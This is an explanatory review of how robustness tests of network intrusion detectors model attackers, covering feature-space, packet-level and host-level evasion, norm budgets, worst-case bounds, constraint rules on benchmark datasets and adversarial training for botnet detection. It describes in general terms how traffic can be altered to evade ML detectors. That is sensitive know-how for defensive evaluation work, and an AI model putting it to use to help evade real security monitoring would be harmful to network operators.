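# Worst-case and realistic attackers in robustness tests of network intrusion detectors and traffic classifiers

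## How evasion tests work and when a worst case is a bound

A network intrusion detector watches the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when some of it looks malicious. Early detectors compared the contents of each packet with hand-written attack patterns. Many newer ones contain a traffic classifier, a model that learns from examples to sort traffic by type. They judge a connection by its outward statistics: its duration, packet count and byte count. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) links the change to encryption, which hides what packets contain but not their number or timing, and to the resources needed to inspect every packet in full.

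Evasion means getting malicious or blocked traffic labelled as harmless or allowed, without changing the model. To test for it, researchers alter malicious traffic that a detector catches, then run it through the detector again. The detection rate is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked samples that the model still labels correctly.

Such a count means little without knowing what the simulated attacker was allowed to do. Many of the testing methods come from image recognition, where an attacker can set each pixel in an image file to any value. An attacker can't set the statistics of a network connection directly, but can change them by sending bigger packets or waiting longer between them. A test that edits the statistics directly may therefore include changes that no attacker could make. It may also omit changes that are easy to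 make, and that error is harder to notice.

### From the attacker's machine to the model

An attacker who controls a laptop inside a company might want to know which services the neighbouring machines offer. They run a scanning program and choose its settings, perhaps a slow scan instead of a fast one, and the laptop turns the scan into packets. Up to this point the attacker decides nearly everything, though some actions need administrator privileges and they can use only the tools available on the laptop.

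That control ends once the packets leave the laptop. Routers and other devices along the path may forward the packets, drop them, or delay them to smooth the load. *RFC 7011* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exporting traffic summaries, groups these actions under "packet treatment". A device on the path captures the passing packets. A metering process then sorts them into flows, typically by shared addresses, ports and transport protocol, and writes a flow record for each one with statistics such as packet count, byte count and duration.

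A flow record depends on the metering device as well as the traffic. *RFC 5470* (Sadasivan, Brownlee and colleagues, 2009) describes a timer that closes a record when no packet of the flow has appeared for a configurable period, so one long pause can split a single conversation into two records. A device that runs short of memory may also close records early. Some devices examine only a sample of packets, such as every hundredth, and their statistics then describe that sample.

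Software then converts the record into a feature vector, the list of numbers that the model receives. The model labels the vector, and if the label is "malicious", the detector sends an alert to a security analyst.

*What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2026) follows the same chain and concludes that an attacker who controls only ordinary machines can act only at its beginning. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that the far end is out of reach because the detector is among the best-protected parts of a network. An intruder with direct access to it could bypass any defence and would hardly need to fool the model. Flow records often count replies too, which complicates the question of what the attacker can change. Replies to a scan come from machines the attacker does not own, but when malware reports to its operator's server, the attacker controls both ends of the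 conversation and can influence both halves of the record.

| Stage | What can vary there | Who controls it | Simulated attack that edits here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's machine | Program, settings, order of actions | The attacker, within their rights on the machine | Host-level change |
| Packets on the path and at the capture point | Size, timing, order, loss | Network devices; the attacker only through what they sent | Packet-level attack |
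| Flow record | Counts, duration, splitting into several records | The network's operator, through the meter's settings | Feature-space attack, if the record's fields serve as features |
| Feature vector | Any number that the model reads | The detector's own software | Feature-space attack |

### Where a test makes the change

A feature-space attack starts at the end of the chain and edits the feature vector. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write the unconstrained version as a search for the nearest vector with the desired label:

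$$\text{minimise } D(x,\hat{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad H(\hat{x}) = t.$$

Here $x$ is the original vector, $\hat{x}$ the edited one, $D$ a measure of distance, $H$ the classifier and $t$ the label that the attacker wants, such as "harmless". The search may change any feature and does not check whether traffic with the resulting statistics could exist. For example, it will accept a flow of three packets whose total size is smaller than its largest packet.

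The constrained version also requires $\hat{x}$ to obey a set of rules $\Omega$. Some rules freeze features that the attacker cannot change. Others fix data types (a packet count is a whole number) or tie features together (total bytes must equal packets times mean size). Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that if the rules capture every constraint of the domain exactly, every vector that obeys them could occur in reality. That condition is hard to meet, because the rules can get the arithmetic right and still omit the limits on what a particular attacker's software can send.

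A packet-level attack edits packets and recomputes the features from them, so the features are arithmetically consistent with one another. In practice the packets usually come from a recording, and Verkerken and colleagues object that altering a recording differs from sending altered traffic. Larger packets use more bandwidth, which can change the timing and order of the surrounding packets. A slower scan may cause packet losses or retransmissions that did not occur in the recording of the fast scan. If the contents are encrypted, an attacker may also have no practical way to add an exact number of bytes to a particular packet.

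To make a host-level change, the researcher does something different on the attacker's machine and records the new traffic. Verkerken and colleagues, who found no earlier work of this kind in a review of 316 papers, define such a change formally. An attacker who controls hosts $\mathcal{H}$ and pursues a goal $\mathcal{G}$ through operations $\mathcal{O}$ makes a host-level change by using different operations $\mathcal{O}' \neq \mathcal{O}$ on the same hosts to reach the same goal. The definition does not require the new traffic to resemble the old or to evade the detector. The number of alternative operations depends on how the evaluator words the goal, since "scan the ports" allows far more of them than "scan the ports slowly with this program".

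### What the attacker knows

A test's threat model states the attacker's assumed goal, knowledge, access and abilities. Where the test makes its changes is one assumption in that model, and what the attacker knows is a separate one. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector's model, which *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists as the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. A black-box attacker knows none of these but, in the usual version, can query the detector by submitting traffic and observing its answer. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the algorithm or some of the features.

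*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a paper on defences for image classifiers, found that studies used the same labels for slightly different threat models. Even the "zero knowledge" attacker in Pierazzi and colleagues' work knows what kind of features the target extracts. An evaluation is easier to judge when it lists what the attacker knows and what outputs from the target they can see.

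Researchers also disagree about how much knowledge to grant the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that a compelling threat model should at least reveal the architecture and training algorithm and allow queries. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers of network detectors seldom have complete knowledge or free access, and that defenders who prepare for attackers who do may spend their effort on the wrong problem. Both positions are reasonable, and they conflict less than they seem to, because an attacker's knowledge is separate from their ability. Knowing the model's parameters helps attackers choose the best of the changes they can already make, but it does not let them shrink a packet that their software cannot shrink. An evaluator can therefore assume a generous amount of knowledge, as a safety margin, while allowing only changes the attacker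 could really make. Pierazzi and colleagues do this in their experiment.

### Norm budgets and gradient searches

Most feature-space tests limit the attacker with a norm budget, which caps how far the feature vector can move. If $\delta$ is the change to the vector, the cap is $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. With $p = \infty$, the size of the change is the largest change to any single feature, so each feature can move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently. With $p = 2$, it is the straight-line distance moved, so a large change to one feature leaves less room to change the others.

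For images, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases the cap on perceptual similarity, since a picture still shows a person the same thing after every pixel value changes slightly. This rationale doesn't carry over to flow records, which people don't judge by eye. Their features also come in different units, so whether one second counts as a bigger change than a hundred bytes depends on how the data is scaled.

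Within the budget, the test needs a way to look for damaging changes. If the model is a neural network, the usual guide is the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step that way:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ is the true label. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps instead, and after each one moves the point back to the nearest allowed vector if it has strayed outside. Both need the gradients of the model or of a substitute for it. Decision trees, which are common in network detection, supply no useful gradients, and a test against them has to search in some other way.

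### When the worst case is a bound

Let $S(x)$ be the set of feature vectors that a test permits for a sample $x$. The worst-case loss over that set is

$$W_S(x) = \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y).$$

Mądry and colleagues average this quantity over the data to get a single measure of robustness. They describe $S$ as formalising the attacker's power to manipulate the input. Adversarial training means training a model to make the average small. The formula is appealing because it covers every method of attack. If the loss is low at the worst point of $S$, it is low everywhere in $S$, however the attacker searches.

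An evaluator of an intrusion detector cares about a different set. Call it the feasible set $F(x)$: all the feature vectors that some permitted action can produce while the attack still achieves its goal. The number worth having is $W_F(x)$, the worst a real attacker could do. If $F(x)$ lies entirely inside $S(x)$, then

$$W_F(x) \le W_S(x),$$

because adding options to a set can only raise its maximum or leave it alone. If even one feasible vector lies outside $S(x)$, the inequality can fail, since that vector may be the one that evades the detector. Calling a test "worst-case" does not settle the matter. The worst case over a set is a bound for an attacker only if the set contains everything that attacker can do.

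Containment is also useless without a value for $W_S$, and that value is hard to get. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), which concerns image classifiers, describes exact checking over a norm budget as computationally intractable in general, so evaluators run an attack instead. An attack returns some vector $\hat{x}$ in $S(x)$, and all that follows is

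$$L(\theta,\hat{x},y) \le W_S(x).$$

A heuristic search thus gives a lower bound on the worst case. The loss it found and the loss a real attacker could cause both lie below $W_S$, and nothing says which of the two is larger. To bound the real attacker from above, the evaluator needs some number $U$ with $W_S(x) \le U$. A certificate supplies one. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe the general idea: swap the hard maximisation for a relaxed one that a computer can solve completely. Because the relaxation only loosens the problem, its maximum is at least as high as the true one. (Randomized smoothing, a different technique, gives certificates that hold with a stated probability.)

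Papers usually report accuracy rather than loss, so a lower bound on the loss becomes an upper bound on robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for image classifiers, warns that a poorly chosen or poorly tuned attack makes models look more robust than they are. Uesato and colleagues attacked published image defences again, using stronger searches under the same norm budget. Measured robust accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% for one defence and from 75% to zero for another. In several cases the defence had made the model's gradients too small or too noisy to follow, so the original search had stalled even though damaging inputs still existed.

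Mądry and colleagues did find some evidence that a gradient search can come close to the worst case. They started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Their experiments used neural networks on small images, so the result only weakly supports trusting a similar search on flow statistics, and it doesn't support trusting one on a detector built from trees. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and a failed search shows only that one attack failed.

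A heuristic search establishes something about the real attacker only if the vector it finds lies in $F$. Someone could then produce that vector, so the evasion is real.

### Two detectors and a ten per cent budget

Containment can fail in both directions, as in this invented example. A malicious flow has a mean packet size of 600 bytes and lasts 2 seconds. The test allows each feature to change by 10%, so it covers sizes from 540 to 660 bytes and durations from 1.8 to 2.2 seconds. The real attacker can only pad packets, which makes them bigger, and delay them, which makes the flow longer.

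Detector A flags any flow with a mean packet size above 560 bytes. The test lowers a flow's mean from 600 to 540 bytes, the detector doesn't flag it, and the evaluator records an evasion. But this attacker can't lower the mean, because padding only raises it, so detector A catches this flow every time.

Detector B flags any flow that lasts less than 5 seconds. The longest duration in the test is 2.2 seconds, so the detector flags every permitted vector and the evaluator records perfect robustness. The attacker inserts a 4-second pause between two packets, so the flow lasts 6 seconds and the detector does not flag it.

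Both mistakes come from the permitted set, which includes a vector the attacker cannot reach and omits one they can. The search is not at fault, because with two features and one threshold, anyone can find the exact worst case over that set by hand.

A bigger budget is the obvious repair, and it works badly. To reach 5 seconds from 2, the test must allow a change of 150%. Applied to every feature alike, that budget permits packet sizes down to minus 300 bytes. It does better to let each feature move in the directions and over the ranges that the attacker's actions allow. Suppose that no packet can exceed 1,500 bytes and that the attacker will not let the flow run beyond a minute:

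| Set that the test searches | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% either way: 540–660 bytes, 1.8–2.2 seconds | Evasion found | No evasion |
| Wide: 540–1,500 bytes, 1.8–60 seconds | Evasion found | Evasion found |
| One-directional: 600–1,500 bytes, 2–60 seconds | No evasion | Evasion found |
| **What the real attacker can do** | **No evasion** | **Evasion** |

The wide set contains everything the attacker can do, so a result of "no evasion" over it would be trustworthy. It is also pessimistic, and the test wrongly reports that detector A can be evaded. The one-directional set also contains all the attacker's options, and here it gives the right answer for both detectors.

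*RobustBench* calls robustness to small norm-limited changes necessary but not sufficient. Detector B fits that description, since it resists 10% changes but the attacker can evade it with a 4-second pause. Detector A fails the norm test but is still safe from this attacker, so such robustness may not even be necessary for network traffic. Detector B's designers could truthfully advertise resistance to 10% changes. By the standard of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the pause would not count as breaking their defence, because they never claimed to withstand it, but a company choosing a detector would still want to know about it.

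All of these verdicts depend on which actions the attacker is permitted. If the flow has ten packets and the attacker can also insert two extra 60-byte packets, the mean packet size falls to 510 bytes and detector A misses the flow. The verdicts also depend on the metering device. If its timer closes a record after 3 seconds of silence, the 4-second pause splits the flow into two short records and detector B flags both. An attacker could avoid the split by spreading the same delay over several gaps, each shorter than 3 seconds.

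### Pierazzi's constraints and side-effect features

Pierazzi and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general framework. They worked mainly on Android malware, but they wrote the definitions for any domain in which attackers alter real objects and software then converts those objects into features. They call the world of real objects the problem space. A valid attack there has to satisfy four kinds of constraint:

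- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can make automatically: what they can add, remove or edit. In the two-detector example these are padding and delay.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object still does its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on a suite of tests that the original and the altered version must both pass. For traffic, a test might check that the scan still returns its list of open ports.
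- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking it often takes human judges.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives whatever ordinary processing comes before the model. A network that smooths out packet timing would erase an evasion that depended on millisecond delays.

They write $\Gamma$ for the four together and $\Omega$ for the rules on feature vectors that follow from them, and they prove two theorems. The first is that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under $\Omega$. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some valid sequence of real changes fools the classifier, but no feature-space attack under $\Omega$ does. That sequence moves the feature vector by some $\delta^\dagger$. Since $\Omega$ permits everything that $\Gamma$ permits, $\delta^\dagger$ satisfies $\Omega$ and is therefore a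 successful feature-space attack, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof uses containment only in the step where $\Omega$ must permit everything that $\Gamma$ permits. This holds automatically if the evaluator derives the feature rules from the attacker's real abilities, but it isn't guaranteed if the evaluator picks a 10% budget because other papers did. Detector B is an example of what can go wrong without that guarantee.

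According to the second theorem, a feature-space attack carries over to reality if, for every feature change that $\Omega$ allows, the attacker knows a valid real change that produces exactly that result. In the terms used earlier, $S$ then lies inside $F$. An attacker editing an image file nearly meets this condition because they can set each pixel separately, but an attacker sending traffic is far from meeting it.

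What usually gets in the way is the side-effect feature. In the Android case, an attacker may want to add one function call because the classifier associates it with harmless apps. The call needs valid parameters and supporting code, and these bring features of their own. An attacker who aims for $x + \delta$ therefore ends up at

$$x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ collects the changes that came along because the object had to remain valid. Pierazzi and colleagues compare it to projection in numerical optimisation. The attacker picks an ideal point, finds it outside the feasible region and has to settle for a point inside.

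Changing traffic has similar side effects. Suppose the example flow sends ten 600-byte packets, 6,000 bytes in total, over 2 seconds. An attacker who wants to change only the duration adds a 4-second pause, which lengthens the flow to 6 seconds. The pause also lowers the rate from 3,000 to 1,000 bytes per second and creates a new gap between packets. A detector that uses only duration misses the flow, while one that also uses gaps might catch it because of the pause.

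Side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attacker, and Pierazzi and colleagues can only partly predict which. If the attacker has already pushed the feature vector as far into the region classified as harmless as the constraints $\Omega$ allow, the side effects $\eta$ cannot help further and will often hurt. If the attacker stopped just across the decision boundary, $\eta$ may leave the vector on either side of it. In domains like software, where nobody can write the constraints as a formula, the attacker generally has to make the change and measure the result.

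The experiment by Pierazzi and colleagues is also relevant to norm budgets. Using white-box knowledge, they transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones to fool two classifiers: DREBIN, which scores an app by the components it contains, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Every app that the transplanting tool could rebuild evaded its classifier, although the tool crashed on between 10% and 27% of the apps, depending on the setting. Evading Sec-SVM did require changing more features, but altering an app still took under 100 seconds in most cases, and general statistics of the finished apps differed little between the two classifiers. They conclude that counting changed features had overstated Sec-SVM's robustness.

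## Editing features in benchmark datasets: what network rules remove

The quality of a constrained feature-space attack depends on its rules, but researchers who use public datasets of labelled flow records often have to write those rules without the network or the attack programs behind the records. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) examined whether such rules make a detector harder to evade. They describe three kinds of rule. First, a feature may accept only certain values, such as 0 or 1. Second, features may depend on one another. For example, only a connection that uses TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, can carry TCP flags. Third, the attacker may be unable to control some features, such as the round-trip time of packets.

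*Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, 2022), the fuller account of the group's experiments, reports that the network rules hardly limited attackers, although the group had expected them to.

### Two old datasets

The experiments used NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. NSL-KDD, a subset of a collection from 1999, describes each connection with 41 features and labels it as benign or as one of four families of attack: probes, denial of service, break-ins from outside ("remote to local"), and takeovers of the administrator's account by an ordinary user ("user to root"). UNSW-NB15, from 2015, was meant as a more modern replacement, and a commercial traffic generator produced its nine kinds of attack.

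Both are now mainly of historical interest, and NSL-KDD has defects that affect any evasion test. Many of its features are redundant, and some values nearly reveal the label. For example, connections marked as IRC, an old chat service, are mostly benign. Detectors trained on it are also weak. In one run that Sheatsley and colleagues describe, the model labelled 2,532 of 6,416 malicious test records as benign before anyone had altered them. An evasion test on that detector starts from the 3,884 records it caught.

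### Rules from protocols and data

Sheatsley and colleagues treat the transport protocol as a "primary feature", one whose value limits what the other features may be. Each rule has the form

$$x_k \Rightarrow (x_1 \in Y_1) \wedge (x_2 \in Y_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_n \in Y_n),$$

where $x_k$ means that the record uses protocol $k$ and $Y_i$ is the set of values that feature $i$ may then take. They chose the primary feature by hand and filled in the rest from the training data. A feature may accompany a protocol if at least one training record contains both. Once every category has its own yes-or-no column, NSL-KDD has 123 inputs. A TCP record may use 112 of them, while a record for UDP, a simpler protocol without connections, may use only 27.

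The group acknowledges that this procedure forbids some traffic that a network would carry but the dataset happens to lack. Its rules also don't enforce arithmetic relations between features, such as the one between the byte count and the number of packets.

The attack changes one feature at a time. It uses the model's gradients to find the feature whose increase or decrease would push the record furthest towards "benign", then applies the network rules. Suppose it is editing a UDP record for TFTP, a basic file-transfer service, and the most effective change is to switch the service to FTP. FTP appears only with TCP, so the algorithm also switches the protocol to TCP, sets to zero every feature that TCP does not permit, and searches only TCP features from then on. It stops when the label flips or when it reaches the limit on changed features.

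The finished record breaks no rule, but changing the service from TFTP to FTP in the record doesn't turn an exploit for a TFTP server into one that works on an FTP server.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack succeeded on 99–100% of the NSL-KDD records and 100% of the UNSW-NB15 records it tried. The same algorithm, without network rules, succeeded on 94–100% of images from two image datasets. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that network rules do not appear to add robustness. The comparison is loose, because the network and image tests differed in much besides the rules (the image models had 784 and 2,700 inputs). The result does show that these particular rules left plenty of room for evasion.

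The success rate on one class of record can also be far below the average. In one NSL-KDD run, the attack succeeded on practically every probe, denial-of-service and remote-to-local record, but on only 3.99% of user-to-root records.

Nearly all the successful edits on NSL-KDD set the service to IRC and raised a count of accesses to sensitive files. Both values are typical of benign records in that dataset, so the attack was exploiting the dataset's quirks. A fixed list of six changes, applied to every record, fooled the neural networks 100% of the time. Decision trees trained on the same data mislabelled between 16% and 50% of those records. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute part of the fragility to skewed features.

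### Five features out of 41

A real attacker may control only a few of these features. Sheatsley and colleagues tested how this limits attacks on NSL-KDD by freezing random subsets of the 41 features and attacking with the rest. They used the records that the model classified correctly and with the most confidence, up to 100 per class. The model classified only 17 remote-to-local records correctly, so the total was 317. They tried up to 1,500 feature combinations for each subset size, making more than 17 million attempts in all. The success rate began to drop noticeably at around 12 controllable features, but was still just under 50% with five.

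An attacker who can change only a few features may still evade a detector, because its label may depend on very few. This test limits how many features the attacker can change, but each one can move across its whole range. Detector B in the earlier example used only duration, so an attacker who controlled duration could evade it without changing any other feature.

Some invented arithmetic shows how far this goes. Suppose that five of the 41 features are decisive, meaning that control of any one of them is enough to flip the label, and that the other 36 are useless. A random draw of five features contains at least one decisive feature with probability

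$$1 - \binom{36}{5}\Big/\binom{41}{5} \approx 0.497.$$

That is close to the measured rate. The real model is surely more complicated, but the calculation casts doubt on one of Sheatsley and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that the fragility is not confined to a handful of features, so removing the skewed ones would help little. But an average near 50% could come from a detector with only five weak points as well as from one with many.

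The average also isn't any particular attacker's chance of success. An attacker who can pad packets and insert delays controls a specific set of features, which may include the decisive ones or none of them. An evaluator needs to know which features the attacker controls, and the average alone doesn't show that.

### Discarding invalid examples or searching for valid ones

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues (2021) made the missing comparison between attacks on the same data before and after enforcing the rules. They first cut NSL-KDD to 11 features, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. Their learning method starts with every rule that can be written in a certain form and removes any that a record breaks. For example, if remote login appears in the data only over TCP, but name lookups appear over both TCP and UDP, the surviving rules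 forbid remote login over UDP and allow name lookups over either. On NSL-KDD, 5,330 rules survived.

They then ran projected gradient descent, which changes many features at once. After more than ten steps, at least 60% of the examples it produced broke a rule, both on NSL-KDD and on a second dataset of phishing websites, and the highest share was 82%. They used a constraint solver to try to repair these examples by changing up to a fifth of their features, and counted those it couldn't repair as correctly classified. On the phishing data, enforcing the rules this way restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy.

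The group also built an attack that changes one feature per step. At ten steps, no more than 10% of its examples broke a rule, and the solver could repair nearly all of them. The rules are therefore a serious obstacle to a search that ignores them, but a much smaller one if the search suits them. This makes the two papers' opposite main findings, that rules add robustness and that they don't, less contradictory than they look.

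Learned rules can also exclude real traffic. When the group learned them from the training records alone, 401 unaltered records in the NSL-KDD test set, or 1.7%, broke at least one. Breaking a rule therefore suggests that a record is unusual but does not prove that it is impossible. A search confined to the rules misses some traffic that can occur, so it cannot set a limit on what a real attacker could do.

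Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, returned to NSL-KDD with a simpler method: they discarded the invalid examples and repaired none. They ran seven standard attacks and kept a record only if it named one protocol, if its service and flags belonged to that protocol, and if its yes-or-no features equalled 0 or 1. As many as 80.3% of the examples failed. For most of the attacks, severity fell by between 52.49% and 99.84% once the invalid examples were gone. (They fault earlier work for neglecting numerical links between duration, packets and bytes, though the filter they publish doesn't check those links either.)

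Grini and colleagues infer that the usual tests greatly overstate the danger. On the same dataset, however, an attack that changed one feature at a time and had the rules built in had succeeded almost every time. Both results can be right, because filtering measures how often a search that ignores the rules happens to produce a valid record. If such a search produces 1,000 evasions and the filter rejects 990, ten remain, but there may be valid evasions close to many of the rejected ones that the search never checked for. The filtered figure corrects the score of that one attack, but it is biased low as an estimate of what an attacker who accounts for the rules could do, which makes the detector look safer than it is.

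Grini and colleagues also found that four of the seven attacks produced no valid examples against a convolutional network, which they take as a sign that complex models resist constrained attacks better. The same doubt applies here, because a search that wasn't designed to follow the rules would also produce no valid examples against a model with many valid evasions.

### Records that contradict themselves

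Some rules don't have to be learned, because they follow from how the software computes the features. Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested eight of these on denial-of-service records from UNSW-NB15. For example, two fields that both hold the total number of bytes must agree. The variance of the packet lengths must equal the square of their standard deviation, and the mean length must lie between the smallest and largest lengths. If no packets came back, every statistic about returning packets must be zero. All 4,937 unaltered records satisfied the eight rules.

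The detector, a small neural network, caught 4,788 of them. The group attacked these with two gradient searches, editing either the 24 timing features, the 25 volume features (packet lengths and byte counts) or both. At the largest budget, a tenth of each feature's scaled range, the results were:

| Features edited | Search | Evasions | Evasions with a new contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fast gradient sign | 2,942 | 58 |
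| Timing | Projected gradient descent | 2,872 | 1,618 |
| Volume | Fast gradient sign | 3,467 | 3,422 |
| Volume | Projected gradient descent | 3,895 | 3,894 |
| Both | Fast gradient sign | 2,910 | 2,867 |
| Both | Projected gradient descent | 3,871 | 3,865 |

The volume attack with projected gradient descent produces the most evasions in the table, but only one of them is a record that the software could have written.

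The low count in the top row is weaker evidence than it seems, because only one of the eight checks, the one on returning packets, covers timing. The other seven concern packet lengths and byte totals, so a record with an average gap longer than its longest gap would pass. The high counts also need care, because several pairs of volume features duplicate each other. An attack that changed both features in a pair together would avoid many of the contradictions, but a constrained search would be needed to find out whether it would still evade the detector.

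Espindola and colleagues also altered packets and extracted the features again. Every resulting record passed, as expected of a packet-level attack, but they did not measure how often those records evaded the detector.

In *Realism versus Performance for Adversarial Examples Against DL-based NIDS*, Alatwi and Morisset (2023) ran ten standard attacks on two datasets, WSN-DS and BoT-IoT. They defined a measure of "attack unrealism" based on the changes each attack made, and found that some attacks performed well without being realistic. An evaluator who keeps only the attack with the highest success rate may therefore be choosing one that produces impossible traffic.

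### Evasion, or a different kind of traffic

An edited record can pass every arithmetic check and still describe harmless traffic. Suppose an edit reduces a flood of 10,000 packets per second to five packets per second. The detector correctly labels the edited record harmless, but the test counts this as an evasion because it compares the detector's answer with the original record's label. The worst-case formula keeps the label $y$ fixed while the record $x'$ changes, which is valid only if the edited record still describes an attack.

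Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, suspect that this happens often. They applied two popular feature-space attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic, and suggest that the resulting misclassifications may be "mere distortions" of the traffic classes rather than signs of a real weakness in the detector. They call their results an initial warning and urge extreme caution in drawing lessons about robustness and defence from such attacks. The concern is most natural for denial of service, because those attacks work through the volume of traffic. A break-in that needs only one well-chosen request could still work after large changes to its traffic statistics.

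In the master's thesis *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection*, Vitorino (2023) calls an example valid if it obeys the constraints of a real communication network, and coherent if it also obeys the constraints of its own class of attack. The trickle is valid traffic but incoherent as a flood. Vitorino concludes that fooling the model does not ensure that the attack still works, and that an altered example is realistic only if it is both valid and coherent.

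The thesis also presents A2PM, a method for producing such examples. It changes records using patterns adapted to each class, with one kind for numerical intervals and another for combinations of values. In case studies on enterprise and connected-device networks, Vitorino found that the changes preserved both properties. Models trained on slightly altered records kept performing well on regular device traffic and became more robust to altered examples.

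Coherence is much harder to check from a dataset than validity. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* approximates it by counting an altered record as the same attack if each feature stays within the range seen for that class. If every flood in the data has a scaled packet rate between 0.75 and 1, the altered flood must stay in that range too, which rules out slowing it to a trickle. But a record whose values are each within range may still describe a flood that does no damage, and an effective flood may fall outside anything the dataset recorded. Running the altered attack against a real target would test coherence directly. This is hardly possible for NSL-KDD because modern hardware and software would behave differently from the network of the 1990s, as Sheatsley and colleagues point out.

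### Traffic that this attacker cannot send

Validity and coherence describe the traffic and leave the sender out. Take a flood record of 20,000 packets, each 60 bytes long, sent within 2 seconds. Three edits to it fail for different reasons:

| Edited record | What is wrong | How an evaluator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean packet size falls to 40 bytes; packet count and total bytes stay the same | No traffic has these statistics | Arithmetic on the record |
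| 20 packets of 60 bytes in 2 seconds | The traffic can exist, but it floods nothing | Send it to a test server |
| The same flood with half the round-trip time | Someone closer to the target could produce it, but this attacker cannot shorten the path | Compare the edit with the attacker's stated abilities |

Dataset rules catch the first edit if they include arithmetic checks, and class ranges would probably catch the second. The third can pass both because it may match records of real floods that someone else sent. Flow data can't show what a particular attacker controls, so that information has to come from the threat model.

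Attackers can also control some features more easily than others. In *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, Teuffenbach and Piatkowska account for the difficulty of manipulating each feature when searching for attacks, and they report the effort an attack requires alongside its success. This is better than treating all features as equally easy to change, provided the assigned difficulties reflect what a real attacker would have to do.

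An attacker who controls every relevant feature still has to produce traffic with the chosen feature values. Sheatsley and colleagues say that doing this by hand is intractable. They suggest using a commercial traffic generator, such as the one behind UNSW-NB15, which accepts constraints on the traffic it creates. That helps only an attacker who can run the generator where the attack has to start. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications*, attribute the difficulty to the rules of well-formed traffic, which the usual attack methods don't follow when they edit features.

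## Training botnet detectors on impossible traffic

Records that no network could produce make a poor test of a detector, but they might still be useful for training one. Adversarial training teaches a model to label attacked records correctly, with the aim of removing weaknesses that a real attacker would exploit. An impossible record may be similar enough to a realistic attack to help. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on botnet traffic, Windows malware and text. In each domain, they trained one model on unrealistic examples, which take little computation to generate, and another on realistic examples, which take much more. They then attacked both models with a realistic method.

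### Two attacks with one budget

A botnet is a group of infected computers that take orders from one operator. The botnet experiment used CTU-13, a public dataset of ordinary traffic and traffic from known infections on a Czech university campus. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) had introduced both the features and the realistic attack. The detector classifies a campus computer by its connections during one minute, grouped by port, the number that identifies a network service. For each of 17 ports, it records the total, smallest and largest values of packets, bytes and duration, along with the number of TCP and UDP connections. This gives 756 features, and the attacker can change the 432 that describe what their own computer sends.

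The FENCE attack assumes full knowledge of the model and looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; Z_1(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le d_{\max} \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \text{ obeys } \Omega.$$

Here $Z_1$ is the model's score for "malicious" and $\Omega$ is the set of network rules. At each step the attack uses the gradient to find the most influential feature that the attacker can change, and this feature determines the port. The attack adds a fixed number of connections on that port, sets how many packets they carry, and recalculates the port's other features to match. If the record has moved further than $d_{\max}$, the attack halves the change until the record is within that limit. It never removes traffic, so the botnet's existing connections continue unchanged.

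Suppose a computer made three connections on one port and sent 400, 600 and 2,000 bytes. The record shows a total of 3,000 bytes and a largest connection of 2,000. If FENCE adds a fourth connection of 5,000 bytes, the total becomes 8,000 and the largest becomes 5,000. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the unrealistic attack in this experiment, solves the same problem without $\Omega$. It can raise the total to 8,000 without changing anything else in the record, even though three connections of at most 2,000 bytes cannot add up to more than 6,000.

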